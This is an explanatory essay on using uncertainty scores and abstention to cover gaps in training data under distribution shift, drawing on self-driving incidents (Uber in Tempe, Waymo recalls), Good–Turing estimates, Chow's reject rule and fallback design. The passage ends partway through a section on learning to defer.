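# Uncertainty estimation as a substitute for complete data coverage under distribution shift

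## Why data collection leaves gaps and what is proposed instead

A machine-learning model learns its task from a finite set of examples, its training data, and is reliably accurate only on inputs that resemble them. In use, it receives a different mix of inputs, the deployment distribution, in which each condition occurs at its true frequency. Any difference between the distribution of the training data and the deployment distribution is a distribution shift. Data coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the conditions of deployment. Coverage is never complete, because some conditions are rare, some are expensive or dangerous to record, and some are ones nobody has thought of. Uncertainty estimation is a proposed way to handle these gaps. For each input, the system computes an uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher where the model is more likely to be wrong. When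 the score is high, the system withholds the model's output and does something safer. Researchers disagree about how much missing data such a score can make up for.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was travelling at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but it was never "pedestrian". Each change erased her tracking history, and without that history the software mostly predicted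 that she would stay where she was. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died.

Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that the system's design made no provision for jaywalkers. That finding about the design does not establish that the training images lacked such scenes, but the case still illustrates the general problem, because the developers had not prepared the system for an ordinary event on a familiar road. It also shows why uncertainty estimation is attractive. The label flickered for several seconds, a sign that the classifier had no stable answer, but the software did not treat this as a reason to slow down. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary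 and, unless the object lay directly in the car's path, did not count it as an obstacle.

### Why more data does not close the gap

The obvious remedy is to collect more data, and it often works. *Distributional Shift and Distributional Uncertainty*, a short explainer on computer vision, describes two options. A developer can train on a much broader range of data to reduce the uncertainty that comes from shift, or detect the inputs on which that uncertainty is high. The first option has limits, because labelling images is expensive and a small network performs well only over a narrow range. A large general model does worse on any one narrow task than a copy of itself fine-tuned (trained further) for that task, but fine-tuning makes the copy more vulnerable to shift. These limits are largely economic, and cheaper computing would ease some of them.

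*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) gives a reason in principle why data collection leaves gaps. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the model's training data. Developers could train a network to recognise such inputs from examples, but there can be infinitely many, so the training set would never be complete. This argument is slightly too broad, because an image classifier can handle endlessly many photographs of cats after training on a finite number. The problem is conditions that resemble nothing in the data, and a large volume of data is poor protection against those.

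Waymo runs driverless taxis in ten large American cities and has driven about 170 million fully autonomous miles. It still filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles on 30 April 2026, because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026). Waymo sent out an interim software update and tightened the weather limits on its cars while it worked on a full remedy. The tighter limits keep cars away from floods but do not improve the software's ability to handle them.

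### The kinds of shift

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define three kinds of shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York. In their notation, x is an input and y is its correct answer, or label. How often each input occurs is p(x), and the probability of each answer given the input is p(y|x).

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. One example is a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night. The pixels differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change. The same shift happens when the camera is blurred, when it rains more than the designers planned for, or when someone imports a car built for American roads to Britain.

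Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. Suppose a shadow on a scan is nine times as likely in patients with a disease as in those without it. A model trained in a clinic where half the patients have the disease will learn to predict disease with 90% confidence when the shadow is present. In a screening programme where one patient in ten has the disease, a patient with the same shadow has a 50% chance of having it. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift, and a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot label examples of that class correctly.

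Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, if doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for hypertension, the distribution of readings doesn't change, but some of the old labels are now wrong.

These differences greatly affect what an uncertainty score can catch. A score computed from the input can react to night-time pixels but not to pure concept shift, where the inputs are the same ones the model used to handle well and only fresh labels will reveal the change. Label shift is an intermediate case because each scan looks normal, though the mix of scans over a month may not.

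### Where a gap can lie

The same review describes the gaps using regions. The largest is the real world, which includes everything the system could encounter. Inside it is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system's makers specify that it should operate. The model captures only part of the ODD, and it has learned some areas within that part badly.

The authors illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare sign is inside the ODD but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model can also fail on a sign that the data cover, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign. Uncovered conditions are those that occur in deployment but have too little training data or none.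 They include the rare sign, and the Chinese sign if the car ever encounters it, but not the sign that the model learned badly because of its training settings.

These gaps also need different repairs. A simple check can sometimes tell whether a system has left its ODD. For example, Uber's software would engage only on roads the company had mapped. Where data are sparse, the developer can collect more or let the system decline to answer. The badly learned sign is harder to handle because it looks like the training data and will pass any check for unfamiliar inputs. Catching it requires a score that tracks the model's errors, not just how unfamiliar the input is.

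The Tempe crash happened well within Uber's operational design domain (ODD). Uber had limited its tests there to 45 mph, non-highway roads and weather without heavy rain or snow, but it had not excluded darkness. An ODD records what a developer intends the system to handle, which may be far more than either the data or the design supports.

### Uncertainty, calibration and abstention

Statisticians distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input itself. If a distant figure at dusk fills six pixels, and a person and a post produce the same six pixels, more images like it will not settle which it is. Gaps in the data produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which the right data would reduce.

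An ambiguous image and a gap in the training data can produce the same average prediction. Suppose that four models, trained separately on the same data, each give the six pixels a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. Their agreement suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. For an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, two of the models give a probability of almost 100% and two almost 0%. The average is again 50%, but the disagreement is evidence that the training data did not settle the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data were sufficient, since four models that learned from the same incomplete data may all be wrong in the same way.

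A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the model. The scan model above was calibrated in the clinic but became badly overconfident in the screening programme, although the model itself had not changed. Calibration is also not enough to identify errors. A model that gives every answer with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong.

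To act on an uncertainty score, a developer sets a threshold. The system abstains when the score is above the threshold, meaning it withholds the model's output and hands the case to a fallback, which can be a human decision, a simpler controller or a safe stop. The answer rate is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. If a system receives 1,000 inputs, abstains on 200 and gets 40 of the remaining 800 wrong, its answer rate is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

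The word "coverage" can mean three different things. In papers on selective prediction, the study of models that may abstain, it means the answer rate. In papers on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers instead of one, it means the probability that the set contains the true answer, or set coverage. Engineers who discuss training sets generally mean data coverage. One system could score 95% in one sense and 40% in another, so it helps to use a separate name for each.

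### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a classifier that can decline to classify an input is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), presented an optimum rule for rejecting an input and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The early work assumed that the statistics of the characters and the noise were known, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that used remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as they usually do under distribution shift.

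*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, introduced the problem to the study of AI accidents as "robustness to distributional change". Their example is a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors. In an office, it might do harm by using harsh chemicals or, having never encountered a pet, try to wash one with soap. Amodei and his colleagues want such a system to recognise its own ignorance, an ability that is rare in people, and not assume that its old habits will carry over.

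The same year, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple way to measure that ignorance in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these numbers as a measure of confidence and found that it tends to be higher for correct answers than for errors or OOD inputs. They also explained that the number is useful for ranking inputs but misleading at face value, because the softmax magnifies small differences. As a result, a network seldom spreads its probability evenly over the classes, even for an input that belongs to none of them. They tested the method with images from other datasets, or distorted ones, as stand-ins for unknown inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly,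 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat.

### The argument and its four conditions

As an argument, the proposal runs like this. No training set will contain every condition in the deployment distribution. But a system need not answer correctly everywhere, so long as it abstains wherever it would have been wrong and something safe happens instead. A good uncertainty score can therefore do the safety work of the missing data. The conclusion follows only if four conditions hold:

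1. The score rises where the model errs, on uncovered conditions as well as familiar ones.
2. Developers can set the threshold without data from the shift.
3. The fallback is safe and has the capacity for the cases it receives.
4. The evidence for the first three conditions carries over to situations that nobody has seen.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the uncertainty score tends to be higher on inputs the model gets wrong. This is encouraging, but the tendency holds across whole datasets, so the model can still be both confident and wrong on individual inputs. Those inputs are the dangerous ones because nothing triggers the fallback.

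Setting the threshold is difficult without samples of the unfamiliar inputs it is meant to catch. The 2017 paper on OOD images introduced a detector called ODIN. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, ODIN cut the share of OOD images that slipped through from 34.7% to 4.3%. A developer can use familiar data alone to set the 95% pass rate, which also fixes the rate of false alarms in ordinary use. But the 4.3% applies only to the OOD images in the test. The figure could be much better or much worse for other kinds of OOD input, and a developer with no samples of them cannot measure it directly.

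Even a good uncertainty estimate can lead to a bad outcome if the fallback is overloaded. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally request a confirmation check first. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog whose delays added to the congestion in some cases. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. Each request may have been sensible on its own, but a shift of this sort affects the whole fleet at once, and a fallback with enough capacity for an ordinary day may not have enough for a power cut. Waymo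 responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

In Tempe, the fallback was the woman in the driver's seat. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. The software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. Uber's system also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them. A better uncertainty score would have helped only if it had led to a faster response than the one Uber had arranged.

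Carrying the evidence over to unseen situations is the hardest of the four. Developers can test a score only on conditions they have examples of, and they could train on those examples instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that safety checks that rely on machine learning may "fail silently and unpredictably" when real inputs differ enough from the training data, and many uncertainty scores are checks of this type. Still, a few hundred examples may be enough to test a score on a condition that would take many thousands to learn, and a system can flag a sign as unfamiliar without having learned what it means. But that helps only with conditions somebody has thought to test. For the rest, trusting the score means assuming that they resemble the tested conditions, which is the same kind of assumption that failed for the model.

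## Estimating how much of the deployment distribution the data misses

Before choosing between more data and an uncertainty score, a developer needs to know how much of the deployment distribution the data misses. The developer can estimate this from a log, even though the missing conditions aren't in it, because the conditions that appear exactly once are a good guide to how often the system will meet conditions that never appeared.

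### Conditions seen only once

Suppose a fleet logs n scenes and its engineers sort them into types, such as "cyclist at dusk" or "lane closed by cones". Type k has probability p_k in deployment. The unseen mass is the total probability of the types missing from the log, which is the chance that the next scene belongs to one of them.

A log of n scenes misses type k with probability (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected unseen mass is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^n over all types. Let f1 be the number of types that occur exactly once. Type k does so with probability n·p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1), because any of the n scenes could be the single sighting. The expected value of f1/n is therefore the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1) over all types, which is the expected unseen mass for a log one scene shorter. With thousands of scenes the difference is negligible, so f1/n estimates the unseen mass. It is called the Good–Turing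 estimate because I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

We can also see this without algebra by removing one scene from the log at random and checking whether its type still occurs among the rest. It doesn't if the type was a singleton, which happens f1 times out of n.

If 10,000 logged scenes include 200 types seen exactly once, the estimated share of deployment scenes whose type is missing from the log is 200/10,000, or 2%. At that rate, a fleet that encounters a million scenes a day would meet about 20,000 of missing types. If the system abstained on all of these, it could answer at most 98% of scenes, and the fallback would have to handle about 20,000 cases a day, plus any false alarms.

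The Good–Turing estimate assumes that scenes are drawn independently from the deployment distribution. Consecutive video frames are not independent. One fallen tree may fill fifty frames, so it no longer counts as a singleton and the estimate comes out too low. Counting separate encounters instead of frames avoids this. Sampling from the wrong distribution is a more serious problem, because a log from Phoenix doesn't show how often it snows in Boston. Good–Turing estimates only the gap left by a finite sample, so the actual gap is likely to be larger when a fleet moves to a new city.

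### Why the gap closes slowly

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Bosch, identifies heavy tails as a particular obstacle to closing the gap between the data and the deployment distribution. A tail is heavy when the probability of increasingly rare events falls so slowly that their combined probability is too large to ignore.

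A power law is the standard model of a heavy tail. Suppose the k-th most common type has probability p_k proportional to k^(−s), where s is greater than 1 and a smaller s means a heavier tail. A log of n scenes will probably contain that type if n·p_k is at least about 1, which is true for k up to roughly n^(1/s). Types beyond that rank are mostly missing. The total probability beyond rank K is proportional to K^(−(s−1)), so substituting n^(1/s) for K gives an unseen mass that falls as n^(−(s−1)/s). Halving the unseen mass therefore takes 2^(s/(s−1)) times as much data.

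| s | Unseen mass after 10,000 scenes | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32 times | 100,000 times |

A developer can estimate which row applies by computing f1/n on a random half of the log and then on the whole log. If the half gives 2.3% and the whole gives 2.0%, doubling the data cut the unseen mass by only 13%, which matches s = 1.25. If s were 2, the half would have given 2.8%. Some tails don't follow a power law. A warehouse robot that handles a fixed catalogue of boxes may face a few hundred types, all fairly common, and a moderately larger log could contain them all.

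### What counts as a type

The estimate depends on how the engineers sort scenes into types, and that choice can move it from almost none of the deployment distribution to almost all of it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, preprint, April 2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to types that appear in a log too rarely for a model to learn. It defines the blind-spot mass B(τ) as the total deployment probability of types with fewer than τ examples. At τ = 1, this is the unseen mass.

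Their main dataset contains 1,674 short windows of readings from wrist-worn motion sensors, covering 12 activities. They also used 275 admissions from a public sample of MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, and sorted them by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With a threshold of five examples, the blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both datasets. They conclude that gaps of this size are a general property of deployed machine learning.

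That conclusion is much too strong. If each of the 12 activities is one type, the blind-spot mass at that threshold cannot exceed 3%, because 12 types with four windows each hold only 48 of the 1,674 windows. The 95% figure comes from splitting the activities further by sensor tilt and movement intensity, until about 1,590 windows lay in types with four examples or fewer. That takes at least 397 types. On a second sensor dataset, the public benchmark PAMAP2, the blind-spot mass also rose as the number of types increased from 14 to 44 and then 78. With the same data and model, even finer types would raise the figure to 100%, and a single type would lower it to 0%. The match between the two datasets is therefore weak evidence about deployment in general.

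The empirical part of the preprint also uses each type's share of the sample as its probability, rather than a Good–Turing estimate. This gives every missing type a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 the blind-spot mass is always zero, however much is missing. Good–Turing estimates the total probability of the types seen exactly r times as (r+1)·f_(r+1)/n, where f_r is the number of types seen r times and n is the sample size. Summing from r = 0 to τ − 1 gives the share of the sample in types with τ examples or fewer, whereas the preprint counts only types with fewer than τ. The correction would therefore raise the 0.949 slightly or leave it unchanged, and it would not address the sorting.

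The samples are also small. The figure of 0.949 means 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred four times or fewer, which is unsurprising when so few patients are spread over so many possible codes. The PAMAP2 data come from two people, and consecutive windows overlap by half, so the windows are far from independent. The authors measured accuracy on the main dataset with only five test windows per activity, so even when all five are correct, their 95% interval for the true accuracy extends down to 57%.

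Pal and colleagues also derive what they call an accuracy ceiling. Overall accuracy equals (1 − B) times the accuracy on well-supported types plus B times the accuracy on the rest. This identity holds for any way of dividing the inputs in two, and it doesn't set a ceiling until someone measures the accuracy on the sparse types. Suppose B is 95% and the model is right 98% of the time on well-supported types. If it guesses at random among 12 activities on the sparse types, its overall accuracy is 13%. If it gets 90% of the sparse types right, its overall accuracy is about 90%.

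The useful part of the preprint is the breakdown by type, which shows a developer where to collect more data. The preprint also gives a version that weights each type by the harm an error would do. In its example, with a threshold of 150 windows, walking contributes nothing because it has 307, while forward and backward falls, with 122 each, contribute the most. Safety engineers need some such weighting because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one.

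Two conditions should count as separate types if the model's accuracy differs between them. If a model does equally well with a tilted sensor and an upright one, splitting the data by tilt only inflates the estimate of how much the data misses. To find out which differences affect accuracy, developers need to test the model on conditions they held out of training.

### The rule of three

Safety engineers often want to know how rare an event named in advance, such as a fatal crash, must be if it hasn't happened yet. If the event has probability p per trial, the chance that it doesn't occur in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). Setting this chance to 5% gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3. So if the event hasn't occurred in n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

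*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, is the best-known application. The US traffic death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a developer would need 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^(−8), or about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would have taken twelve and a half years to drive that far.

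Unseen types can be common in total even when each one is rare. By the rule of three, a type that has not appeared in 10,000 scenes probably has a frequency below 0.03%. But if the Good–Turing estimate of the total frequency of unseen types is 2%, there could be 67 or more of them.

In a test of how a car handles a particular condition, only encounters with that condition count as trials. To show that the car mishandles fewer than 1% of closed lanes, for example, a developer needs it to handle 300 in a row without a failure. If the car meets one closed lane every million miles, that takes 300 million miles of driving.

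### Rare conditions after 271 million miles

Waymo reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is well above the 170 million miles cited in news coverage of its flood recall and very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. The comparison with Kalra and Paddock's figure is loose, because the rule of three assumes an unchanging system and Waymo has repeatedly updated its software.

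The mileage is still good evidence about averages. In its own comparison, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on a benchmark that excludes freeways. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

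The same cars kept failing in particular conditions. The clearest details come from Waymo's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo's flood recall is weak evidence of missing data, because more pictures of floods might not have helped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car in the incident that led to the recall had detected the flood water before driving on.

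Closed freeway lanes are a better example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane. Waymo said that in May the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It suspended freeway driving and updated the software to recognise such zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

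*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states.

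Another recall, filed on 19 November, concerned police hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A list of object types would probably have included an officer directing traffic, but is less likely to have included one who is then hidden. Combinations like this are one reason the tail is so long.

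These cases show that failures in unusual conditions can persist after very large mileage. Missing data may not explain every failure, since some involved the car's priorities. Total mileage also overstates Waymo's experience with freeway closures, because the company launched freeway service only in 2025. The flood and construction-zone filings do not describe the cars' uncertainty scores, so we can't tell from them whether a better score would have prevented these events.

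### When more data is the better purchase

The scaling law above underestimates how much data helps because it treats each type as unrelated to the others. If that were right, a thousand examples of lanes closed by cones would teach a model nothing about a lane closed by barrels. Models do transfer some of what they learn, and a model pretrained on a very broad collection of images may need few or no examples with barrels. Broad pretraining in effect merges types. Pal and colleagues suggest doing this on a smaller scale for wearable sensors, by correcting the readings for orientation so that a watch worn at an angle is no longer a new condition. Merging types like this could close more of the gap than years of extra logging.

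The law also applies to a fleet that records whatever it encounters. To log 1,000 examples of a condition that occurs once in a million scenes, it must record a billion scenes. A developer who knows about the condition can instead stage it on a test track or simulate it, and the effort required doesn't depend on how rare the condition is on the road. Simulation can also supply examples too dangerous to stage.

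But targeted collection and simulation work only for conditions people have thought of. Abrecht and colleagues warn that synthetic data, like recorded data, can miss parts of the real distribution. They prefer recordings from varied real conditions because these also capture details that nobody specified. The world also changes. Many datasets for training object detectors contain no electric scooters, so a detector trained on them would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

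Developers can also know about a condition and fail to fix it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but *The Straits Times* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the update.

Abstaining based on a single uncertainty score can in principle catch thousands of conditions that nobody has listed, but it never makes the system more capable. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars away from closed lanes, as it did with floods, but avoiding closed lanes means giving up freeway service.

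Whether abstention or targeted data collection is cheaper depends mainly on how the missing probability is spread over types of conditions, because the cost of abstention grows with their total frequency and the cost of collection grows with their number. Suppose a fleet meets a million scenes a day, a remote operator costs $2 per case, and a campaign to collect data on one condition costs $500,000. If the condition occurs once in 1,000 scenes, handing every case to an operator costs $730,000 a year, and the campaign pays for itself in about eight months. If it occurs once in 10,000 scenes, the operators cost $73,000 a year, and the campaign takes almost seven years to pay for itself. If that same one in 10,000 were spread over a thousand different conditions, the operators would still cost $73,000 a year, but a thousand campaigns would cost $500 million, and the developer would have to know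 what all the conditions were.

This calculation makes abstention look better than it is because it leaves out false alarms. At the 95% pass rate used in the ODIN experiments, the score would flag about 50,000 ordinary scenes a day, and having operators handle them would cost more than $36 million a year. Keeping that cost down to $73,000 would require a score that flags only one ordinary scene in 10,000 and still catches the unusual ones. The calculation also assumes that an operator can answer in time, which operators could not always do in the San Francisco blackout. A car moving at freeway speed towards a closed lane may have no safe way to wait for an answer. In that case, the developer has to pay for the data or keep the car off the freeway, however rare the closures are.

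## Choosing the fallback and when to use it

A developer who relies on an uncertainty score has to choose a fallback and then decide how uncertain the system must be before it abstains. Both choices depend on how often the fallback goes wrong, how long it takes and how many cases it can handle at once.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that roboticists should judge the whole robot, not only the model inside it. The paper sets out research questions and reports no experiments, but it illustrates the point with a delivery drone. The drone will probably be fine if it fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away, but it may crash if it misses a nearby tree. Landing is a safe response to uncertainty only if the drone doesn't come down on a busy road. A robot in motion must also always take some action, however unsure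 its model is.

### Comparing four fallbacks

| Fallback | How it goes wrong | Delay | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | The person misjudges the scene | Seconds if someone is free, longer in a queue | The number of people on duty |
| Simpler controller | It handles few situations and may rely on the same faulty sensor | Almost none | One in every machine |
| Safe stop | The machine stops somewhere dangerous | The time to reach a safe place | The space available for stopping |
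| Refusal | The task stays undone | None for the system, but the user must find another way | The alternatives open to users |

Waymo's remote assistance is a large-scale example of a human fallback. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents answer specific requests but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car can reject their advice. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, or about 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. This is a small part of the total delay, because an agent must also be free, look at the scene and decide. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

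People also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that is critical of the industry, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. All seven companies that Markey questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One incident doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that the car's check on the human can fail. None of the seven would disclose how often their cars receive help, so outsiders can't tell how heavily the companies rely on this fallback.

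A simpler controller, such as the Volvo automatic emergency braking that Uber had turned off in the Tempe car, avoids the wait. But a controller that only brakes can't take a car through a junction, and one that uses the same blinded camera as the main system may fail with it. Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing a robot arm's learned grasp with one computed by classical methods, or using extra sensors to estimate whether the grasp will work.

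Whether a stop is safe depends on where the machine stops. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants the industry to set a minimum standard for its "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it can't continue. Cars at level 4 of the industry's scale must reach that state without human help. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car may not deserve to count as level 4 if it pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not.

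Refusal works best before a task begins. A robot arm can leave an unfamiliar object on the table rather than risk dropping it. A taxi company can refuse trips in a storm, but that leaves passengers without a ride. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith said that keeping driverless cars away from major events might work in the short term but not permanently, because emergency room staff still have to get to the hospital.

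A developer can combine these fallbacks. For example, a car might slow down, request help, and pull over if no answer comes within ten seconds. Sinha and colleagues add that a robot can often avoid needing a fallback, as when a drone flies gently in regions where it has little data.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule for when to abstain is simple to derive. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention always costs c. Let p be the probability that the model's most likely answer is right. Giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, and giving any other answer would cost more. Abstaining costs c. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as:

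p < 1 − c

If a human review costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%. With only two possible answers, its confidence in the likelier one is never below 50%, so abstaining never lowers the expected cost if a review costs at least half as much as an error.

Some errors are more harmful than others. If an error has a loss of L instead of 1, the confidence threshold becomes 1 − c/L. For the drone, L is much larger for missing the tree than for missing the distant bird, so the drone should need more confidence before it treats the space ahead as clear.

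The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability, so it can fail when shift makes the model's stated confidence wrong. Suppose that c is 0.2 in the scan example, so the model answers whenever its confidence is at least 80%. In the clinic, its 90% confidence is accurate, so answering has an expected loss of 0.1 and is the right choice. In the screening programme, only half of the patients with the shadow have the disease, so answering has an expected loss of 0.5 and the model should abstain, but it still answers because its stated confidence remains 90%.

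Chow's rule makes the wrong choice only when the stated confidence and the true probability lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra loss is then the distance from the true probability to the threshold, which can't exceed the gap between the true probability and the stated confidence. If confidence is off by two percentage points, a wrong choice adds a loss of at most 0.02 per input. In the screening programme, the gap is 40 points and the extra loss is 0.3 for every scan with the shadow.

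A developer who knew how common the disease was in the screening programme could correct the confidence to 50%, but in general nobody knows the size of the gap in advance.

### A million inputs

If A is the answer rate and R is the selective risk, the average cost per input of a system that abstains is:

A × R + (1 − A) × c

Neither number means much alone. A system that answers one easy input in a million and abstains on the rest is useless, even though its selective risk is close to zero.

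In a hypothetical case, a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, 2% of them from conditions its data doesn't cover. It gets 30% of these uncovered inputs wrong and 1% of the rest. A detector flags 80% of the uncovered inputs and 5% of the covered ones. The system abstains on every input the detector flags.

| | Uncovered | Covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors without the detector | 6,000 | 9,800 | 15,800 |
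| Alerts | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
| Inputs answered | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |
| Errors left | 1,200 | 9,310 | 10,510 |

The answer rate is 93.5%, and the error rate falls from 1.58% to a selective risk of 1.12%. The gain is modest, even though the detector catches four-fifths of uncovered inputs, because nearly nine-tenths of the remaining errors are on covered inputs, which it isn't designed to catch. Only a quarter of its alerts concern uncovered inputs. Even a perfect detector would prevent only 6,000 of the 15,800 errors. To reduce errors further, the developer needs a model that is more accurate in ordinary conditions, or a score that also tracks the model's errors there.

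The table also generously assumes that the model does no worse on the uncovered inputs the detector misses than on the ones it catches. The missed inputs are the ones that resemble covered data by the detector's measure, and the same resemblance may make the model badly wrong about them. If the model gets 60% of them wrong, they add 2,400 errors instead of 1,200, which raises the total to 11,710 and the selective risk to 1.25%. The number of alerts stays the same, so the daily workload would not reveal the extra errors.

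Now suppose the deployment distribution changes so that uncovered inputs make up 10% of the total, and the developer keeps the same detector and threshold. Alerts almost double, to 125,000, and the selective risk rises to 1.66%, which is higher than the system's original error rate without a detector. Selective risk therefore depends on the deployment distribution, and a value measured before deployment may not hold after a shift.

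### When the human is wrong too

The error counts so far exclude the 65,000 flagged inputs. If human reviewers handle these inputs, the reviewers' mistakes count too. The system would have made 5,290 errors on them, or 8.1%, if it had answered them itself. If the reviewers get more than 8.1% wrong, the whole system is less accurate than it was without the detector.

Suppose the reviewers are much better than this and get only 2% wrong. On the uncovered inputs, they make 320 errors where the model would have made 4,800. On the false alarms, they make 980 where the model would have made 490. Review therefore prevents 4,480 errors on the uncovered inputs but adds 490 on the false alarms.

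Learning to defer is a method for building the human's errors into the decision. Let h(x) be the probability that the human is wrong on input x, and let c now stand only for the cost of consulting them. The system should hand over the case when:

1 − p(x) > h(x) + c

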